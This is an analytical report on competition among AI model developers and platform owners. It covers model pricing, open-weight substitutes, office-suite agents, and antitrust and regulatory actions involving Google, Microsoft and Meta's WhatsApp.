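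Nadella presents Copilot and GitHub as a way for customers to avoid depending on one model, but customers may come to depend more on Microsoft instead. Work IQ supplies a customer's data to whichever model answers, so the customer can replace Claude with GPT-6 with little change for employees, but would have to reconnect all of that data to replace Copilot. The 90% figure is weak evidence that users prefer automatic choice, since many people leave such settings alone.

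A developer that sells directly can avoid some of this. It can learn which tasks fail, adjust the product and help the customer use it for more work. A company that has redesigned its claims department around Claude is harder for a competitor to win over than one whose employees occasionally get an answer from Claude through Copilot. Peterson reports that Anthropic has committed $100 million to a plan to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. They will build systems alongside customers. Microsoft has its own division of such engineers, called Frontier Co.

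### In-house and open-weight substitutes

A platform owner can bargain harder if it has its own model. Sweezy reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (June 2026) that Microsoft had its own frontier models and that its revised agreement with OpenAI let it compete directly. A Microsoft model doesn't have to be the best to affect what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. In the email example, a small model that is right 95% of the time keeps the price below a cent even if Microsoft never uses it.

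Open-weight models are a similar alternative for companies that cannot train their own. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights of such a model and run it, and many hosting companies may sell access to the same model, so its creator cannot set the price. Nadella said customers increasingly ask whether they can own the weights.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

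Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with Ergo and $1 with Claude, and the tasks resemble those on Amazon's test.

| | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 85% |
| Price per attempt | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Average total cost if a failure costs $1 | $0.45 | $1.15 |
| Average total cost if a failure costs $4.50 | $1.68 | $1.68 |
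| Average total cost if a failure costs $60 | $21.10 | $10.00 |

A company saves money by choosing Claude over a model that costs 90% less if a failure costs it more than $4.50, which is a few minutes of a programmer's time.

A router can improve on both choices if it can detect failures cheaply. It could give every task to Ergo, run automatic tests, and send only the 35% that fail to Claude. The average cost would be 45 cents per task, and at least as many tasks would succeed as with Claude alone. Anthropic would receive an average of 35 cents per task instead of a dollar. This works well for software with thorough tests but badly for legal memos, where an error may go unnoticed until a client acts on it.

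### Whether model prices fall to cost

The argument that models will become a commodity starts with two companies selling the same thing to customers who can switch freely. Either company can win all the business by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price only just covers the cost. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) contrast this prediction with the opposite fear, that a few developers will dominate the market.

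Prices for a given standard of work have fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition became the main cause from May 2024. Du's index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of all market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly like going from two equal competitors to five.

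Developers rarely cut the price of a model they are already selling. On OpenRouter, weighted by use, proprietary models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions usually arrived at about the same price as the models they replaced. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that individual models' posted prices also barely changed between August 2025 and February 2026, although switching between models there takes little technical effort.

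As a result, the average price that customers paid on OpenRouter stayed fairly stable during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens of input and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of output. Customers spent the savings on better models. A developer can therefore keep its price as long as it keeps releasing models that customers want to switch to. If it stops, it has to charge much less, because the price of a given level of quality falls sharply within a year.

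Anthropic has faced some price pressure. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 3.4% of the revenue it would otherwise have earned. At that rate, its prices would fall by about 13% in a year, whereas Roodman and Bye found that the lowest price for meeting a fixed standard falls 13-fold.

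A gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 is hard to reconcile with prices falling to the cost of serving customers. It fits better with a weaker version of the argument, in which competition forces developers to spend the margin on their next model. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion nearly covered all its costs, including research, leaving an operating loss of $1.26 billion, or less than 4% of revenue.

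### Why customers do not simply take the cheapest model

Open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than proprietary models with similar test scores, yet their share of all tokens there fell from 45% in August 2025 to a quarter in December. Demirer and colleagues reported the same price gap in a shorter 2026 version of the research. Test scores may miss differences in quality that matter to customers, who may also worry about privacy or support. Three of the economists, including Fradkin, worked for Amazon or Microsoft, which sell access to both kinds of model.

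Customers need much more capable models for some uses than for others. On an index of test scores from 0 to 1, the models used on OpenRouter averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. The best available model scored above 0.7, but nine-tenths of all tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower. Most customers do not need frontier models for most of their work, so developers can charge a premium only for the hardest part of it.

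Their lead on that part can also be short-lived. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on a demanding programming test called SWE-bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, PitchBook reports. Newer models have since replaced both. Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from 144% to 47%, which Mowshowitz links to a period when OpenAI's new model impressed users and several versions of Claude disappointed them. The price cuts also contributed, and summer holidays may have too. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter, so if customers were turning to OpenAI, it was mostly for new work.

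On OpenRouter, the leading model usually kept its position for only a few months. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 existed that February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each held the largest share at some point that year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly small, young software companies, though, and a bank would probably switch models more slowly.

Switching costs money even when the new model is cheaper, because engineers have to rewrite instructions tailored to the old model, connect the new one to other software and test the results. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a month and could save 20% by switching, but the work would cost $60,000. Recovering that would take six months, and by then a better model would probably have appeared. With the same 20% saving, a company that pays $5 million a month would save $1 million a month. Its switching costs would be higher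 too, but seldom a hundred times higher. Switching costs therefore protect developers least against losing large customers, a small number of whom provide most of the revenue in Ramp's data.

Hosts of the same open-weight model come closest to selling identical products, because they run the same parameters. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten hosts. Demirer and colleagues compared changes in price and use for the same model on the same day. They estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. Its revenue then rises by about 1%, so the cut raises profit only if producing a token costs less than about a tenth of its price. Prices for the same model also varied widely between hosts, partly because some hosts were faster.

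That estimate measures customers' immediate reactions, and they probably respond more strongly over several months. OpenRouter's software also makes some of the choices for them. Even so, the weak response is surprising for a product that is supposed to be the clearest example of a commodity.

Limited computing capacity also keeps prices up. Suppose two developers compete for 100 customers, and each has enough computers to serve 60. If one cuts its price, it can still serve only 60, and the other 40 have to pay what its rival charges. Neither therefore has much reason to lower its price to cost. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so it had little to gain from a price war. This could change when the data centres that developers have ordered come into use, since companies with idle machines have good reason to cut prices.

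Investors' returns depend heavily on whether margins hold. Peterson calculated the revenue Anthropic would need in ten years to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, if investors want a return of 15% a year. It would need $879 billion a year if its cash margin eventually reaches 40%, or $1.47 trillion if the margin reaches 25%. For OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion, the figures are $797 billion and $1.32 trillion. Peterson suggests that investors may also be counting on other income, such as royalties on drugs that companies discover with a developer's models.

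### Moving into the office suite

OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to build the products in which people use their models. In October 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Excel, a panel beside the spreadsheet that can explain a formula, trace an error or change the assumptions in a forecast. OpenAI released its own Excel add-in in March 2026. A finance team can use either without leaving Excel, which removes one of Copilot's main advantages.

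Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. A user gives the agent access to a folder and asks for a finished piece of work, such as an expense report compiled from photographs of receipts. Claude models also power Microsoft's competing agent, Copilot Cowork. Anthropic therefore earns some money from Microsoft when a customer chooses Copilot Cowork, but it keeps the customer only if it sells them Cowork itself.

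How much these products depend on Microsoft varies with the way they reach a company's information.

| Route | What the agent can reach | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Files in a folder | Saved documents and spreadsheets | The user's and the employer's |
| Add-in | The document that is open | The employer's, through an add-in system that Microsoft controls |
| Connector | Email, calendars and shared files | The employer's, through interfaces that Microsoft controls |
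| Operating the screen | Whatever the user can see and click | No special interface, though a product's terms may forbid it |

An agent that works on saved files is the hardest for Microsoft to stop. Word and Excel file formats follow a published standard, so Claude can write a spreadsheet without using Excel. But an agent with only the saved file won't have, for example, the email that explains why a figure changed, and it may be working on an old copy while colleagues edit the shared one.

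Connectors solve that problem but make the agent more dependent on Microsoft, which can limit requests to its interfaces and charge for them. An agent that makes thousands of requests to complete a task is more exposed to such limits than a chatbot that looks up one document. The agent can avoid the interfaces by operating the screen, but this is slower, and a small change in the layout can cause the agent to make mistakes.

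Microsoft would annoy its own customers if it blocked the connections altogether, since many companies pay for both Copilot and Claude. It could more easily give Copilot new functions first, or make access slower and more expensive for outside agents. A customer might then conclude that Copilot is the better product without knowing that Microsoft had put outside agents at a disadvantage.

The links that developers create between their models and business data can also make those models easier to replace. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking models to data and software, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later adopted it. A company can build a link to its customer database once and use it with any of their models. The protocol helped Anthropic reach more data without connecting each system separately, but a customer that leaves Claude can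 use the same links with ChatGPT or Copilot.

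## What competition law allows

Competition law permits most of what incumbents do with their assistants. A company may grow large, improve its own products and usually choose whom it deals with. The rules are stricter for a dominant company, meaning roughly one that could raise its prices or let its product get worse without losing many customers.

An authority has to define a market, prove that a company dominates it, and show that the company's conduct keeps rivals out by means other than a better product. The company can reply that the conduct benefits customers, and the court or authority weighs that benefit against the harm. American law (section 2 of the Sherman Act) and EU law (Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) follow this outline, though EU law is stricter on dominant companies.

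| Conduct | When a dominant company may break the law |
|---|---|
| Paying to be the default | Its contracts close a large part of the market to rivals |
| Tying an assistant to another product | The two are separate products, customers cannot get the main one alone, and rivals lose the chance to compete |
| Refusing access to a platform | Rivals cannot compete without it, or the company built the platform for outsiders and then shut some of them out |
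| Charging little or nothing | The price is below cost and, in the United States, the company could later recover its losses |

A free assistant rarely meets the test for predatory pricing. Google's search page earns far more from advertising than its written answers cost, so a rival would struggle to prove that Google runs the page at a loss. The main cases therefore concern default settings, tying and access.

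### Google's deals for search and Gemini

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its exclusive default agreements covered about half of all American searches, which kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. His September 2025 remedies ruling also applies to the Gemini app. Chatbots were outside the market in which Google had broken the law, but Mehta wanted to stop Google from using the same kind of contract to win the chatbot market.

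- Google may not sign exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.
- It may not make a phone maker install Gemini in order to get the Play app store or a share of search revenue.
- It must give qualifying competitors some of its search index and user data, and sell them search results. A chatbot developer can apply.

Samsung can therefore preinstall ChatGPT even if Google pays it to preinstall Gemini. But Google kept Chrome and may still pay for placement. Mehta feared that a ban on payments would badly hurt the companies that rely on them, such as the browser maker Mozilla. He also thought that well-funded AI developers were already a stronger challenge to Google than other search engines had been for years.

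OpenAI would probably lose a bidding contest for placement even without exclusivity. At its current advertising revenue of $1.80 per person, a default that brought in 10 million light users would earn it about $18 million a year. At $63 each, those people are worth about $630 million a year to Google. Google could match OpenAI's bid if the placement protected 3% of that $630 million.

The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but bar Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case argue that without such a ban Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wants the whole finding reversed,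 arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). If Google wins, the limits on Gemini deals will end too, because they depend on the finding about search.

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they are arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond the judge's order.

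### Office software at a lower price

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has twice dealt with products that Microsoft bundled into its software. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without the media player that had outcompeted RealNetworks. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, so buyers had no reason to choose the one without the player. By April 2006 Microsoft had sold fewer than 2,000 copies of that version of Windows XP.

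The Commission paid more attention to price in the Teams case. Slack complained in July 2020, and in September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft. Microsoft must sell its office suites without Teams for less than the versions that include it. After rivals said the price gap it first offered was too small, Microsoft widened the minimum gap by half for some suites. It must also let competing products work with its software and let customers take their data out of Teams. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on data and compatibility last ten.

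Whether a standalone developer can compete depends on the size of the discount for taking the suite without its assistant. In the earlier example of an office worker, the developer could charge at most $7 a month plus that discount. Serving the worker cost it $9 a month, so it would lose money with a $1 discount and break even with a $2 discount.

Microsoft 365 Copilot already meets this standard, because customers can refuse it and save $30. Copilot Chat is closer to the old Teams, since every business subscription includes it. Google's decision to put Gemini into all its Workspace plans resembles the Teams case even more, but an authority would first have to show that Google dominates office software, where Microsoft is the stronger company.

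The commitments are also a weak legal precedent because they ended the case without a fine or a finding that Microsoft had broken the law. They came more than five years after the complaint, and Salesforce had long since bought Slack.

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over Copilot under consumer law rather than competition law. It alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan that kept the old features and the old price. The annual price of the Personal plan had risen from A$109 to A$159, and subscribers found the Classic plan only if they began to cancel.

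Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan. The regulator did not have to prove that Microsoft was dominant or that its conduct had harmed a rival, so consumer law is simpler to use than competition law in cases like this. But consumer law only requires a company to describe its offers accurately. Microsoft would have had a good defence if it had advertised the Classic plan clearly, and it could lawfully have offered no such plan.

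### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Companies such as airlines and shops answer customers on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. OpenAI and smaller developers used the same interface to offer their chatbots as contacts that people could message. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose chatbots from the interface starting on 15 January 2026, leaving only its own assistant, Meta AI.

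Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* explains that the authority treated this as possible tying, because Meta had put the assistant in front of users who had not asked for it. In December 2025 the authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy, saying in *A576* (2025) that the exclusion could do irreparable harm while the case continued.

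Meta replied that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). The authority's findings weaken that defence, since chatbots accounted for less than 1% of message traffic, and OpenAI had offered to contribute to Meta's costs but received no answer (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, *WhatsApp ordered by Italy to suspend ban on AI chatbots*, 2025).

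The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025. Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee in March 2026 and offered them a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026)). Italy had already closed its own case because the Commission's now covered Italy too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*.

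The Commission objected to the fee because it considered that the fee would have the same effect as a ban. If Meta charged 5 cents per reply, someone who asked three questions a day would cost a developer $4.50 a month in fees, compared with about 18 cents for computing. ChatGPT earns about 15 cents a month in advertising from each user who does not subscribe, so no free chatbot could pay such a fee for long.

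An interim measure like this one requires less proof than a final decision. The Commission must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken the law, and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm. The Commission had last used this power in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. The order against Meta lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue, or about $20 billion based on its 2025 revenue.

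To win the main case, the Commission must meet the full standard of proof. Normally a company that refuses access breaks EU law only if rivals cannot compete without it. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that the threshold is lower for a company that has withdrawn access it once gave. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in February 2025, after Google kept an app for finding electric car chargers out of Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that access need not be indispensable if the company built its platform for others to use. Italy's highest administrative court then upheld the original decision against Google, according to DLA Piper (2025).

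This approach favours the Commission because Meta built its business interface for other companies. But Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether chatbots need WhatsApp or just find it useful, and ChatGPT's record helps Meta on that point. OpenAI said in 2025 that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, when it had 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT lost that access in January 2026 but kept growing, to 1.2 billion by September. A small chatbot that reached most of its users through WhatsApp would have a much stronger case that it needs the app.

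Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, according to a statement quoted in Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The complaint has some merit, because an order could have allowed a fee that covered Meta's costs. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban, and that the new fees gave real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

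The same dispute then began in Britain over agents. On 9 December 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Meta. It said Meta had launched its agent Muse on 23 November with privileged access to WhatsApp's users while blocking several competing agents. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the CMA told Meta it intended to restore the rivals' earlier terms during the investigation. The CMA had not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

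The June order lets people message ChatGPT on WhatsApp, but it does not give ChatGPT a button like Meta AI's. It is also little help to agents on platforms that never admitted them. Amazon never opened its shop to outside shopping agents, so those agents would probably have to prove that they cannot compete without access to it. Amazon's suit against Perplexity relies mainly on laws against unauthorised access to computers.

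### Rules that apply without proof of abuse

The EU and the UK have each passed a law that sets duties for the largest platforms in advance. Once the authority designates a company, it can enforce the duties without proving in each case that the company harmed competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) did not help in the WhatsApp dispute because its list of duties is fixed. Its rule on opening up messaging protects rival messaging services, and chatbots are not messaging services.

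Android fits the list better. The DMA requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how this applies to AI assistants, with a six-month timetable. Gemini can respond to a spoken phrase, see what is on the screen and act in other apps. An outside assistant such as ChatGPT needs the same functions to compete as an agent, for example to move a meeting instead of only explaining how to do it.

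The DMA requires Google to share data on rankings, queries and clicks with other search engines on fair terms. In a parallel proceeding, the Commission set out to decide whether chatbot developers also qualify. Access to this data could help developers most where Google's advantage is hardest to copy. But the data must be anonymous, and removing rare queries to protect privacy also removes some of the most useful ones.

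Google objects that opening Android so widely could put users' privacy and security at risk. An assistant that can read the screen and press buttons could seriously harm users if its developer were careless or dishonest. But Gemini needs the same powers, so this risk is a better argument for strict conditions on every assistant than for reserving the functions for Google's own.

In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, the British form of designation. The designation included AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. This reflects the difference between an embedded assistant and a general-purpose chatbot. Google's power in search gives the regulator authority over answers on the search page, but Gemini still has to compete with a larger ChatGPT.

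The CMA used the designation to require Google to let websites keep their pages out of its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search. Almost no sites have opted out, so the rule has done little to reduce Google's advantage in free content, though websites can now threaten to opt out when they negotiate with Google. In January 2026 the CMA also proposed requiring choice screens for search on Android phones and in Chrome.

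### Acting early or waiting

Authorities want to act before the market settles. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued that the market for assistants could tip, with one company getting so far ahead that others could no longer catch up. She said that authorities had sometimes acted too late in earlier technology markets, and the Teams case supports that view.

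Whether one company can come to dominate the market for assistants depends partly on how assistants learn. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two kinds of learning in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). If data from each user improves the product for everyone, a company with more users can improve its product faster and so attract more users. If the product learns only about the person who supplied the data, that person becomes harder for rivals to win over, but a newcomer can still compete for everyone else.

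A chatbot's memory lets it learn about each user from that user's own conversations, whereas search engines learn from everyone's clicks. Chatbot developers can also train later models on users' conversations, but no developer has yet gained a lasting lead this way. Ribera's warning is therefore more convincing for search data than for a few months' access to WhatsApp.

The companies reply that people want assistants inside the products they already use, and that ChatGPT's success shows newcomers can still enter the market. Integration does have benefits, such as access to a person's messages and files. But most of these remedies still allow integration. Microsoft can still sell Teams as part of its suite, and Meta AI stays in WhatsApp.

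ChatGPT's rise is good evidence that a newcomer could enter in 2022 with a product no incumbent offered. It is weaker evidence that a small developer can enter in 2026, when it has to compete with OpenAI as well as Google and Meta. Mehta cited the growth of AI rivals as a reason for restraint. That was reasonable for a remedy meant to open up search, but OpenAI's ability to raise billions of dollars doesn't protect a start-up that depends on WhatsApp.

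An early order makes sense when it costs little and the harm from not making it would be hard to reverse. Suppose free access costs Meta $10 million a year, and there is a 5% chance that the ban would cause $1 billion of lasting harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so the order is worth making even though the ban would probably do no damage. But an authority can justify almost any order this way by imagining a large enough harm, so courts ask for evidence of both illegality and urgency. Steptoe notes that in 2001 an EU court suspended an interim order against the data company IMS Health within months because it doubted the Commission's legal case.

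Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that American judges have been too cautious, finding that Google broke the law but letting it keep its main competitive advantages. In September 2026 a second judge declined to make Google sell parts of its advertising technology business. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

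### What each remedy would change

The remedies affect different parts of the displacement argument. The remedies for defaults and access mostly weaken the premise that incumbents reach users at almost no extra cost.

| Remedy | Acts on | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusive deals for Gemini (US) | Defaults | Incumbents reach users almost for free, because rivals can share the same phone |
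| Choice screens (UK proposal) | Defaults | The same, but only slightly if most people choose the product they know |
| Suites without Teams at a discount (EU) | Price | Incumbents can fund an assistant from other income, if the same rule applied to assistants |
| Free access to WhatsApp (EU) | Access | Incumbents reach users almost for free, because rivals get the same audience |
| Android functions for rival assistants (EU) | Access | A good enough embedded assistant replaces a chatbot, because the chatbot can do more |
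| Search data and results for rivals (US, EU) | Access | Incumbents can serve an assistant more cheaply, but only for the cost of search |

No remedy affects Google's cheaper chips or most of its advertising profits, since a company may lawfully have low costs and spend its profits on new products. No authority has ordered changes to the developers' dependence on cloud providers either, despite the risks that the FTC's staff described.
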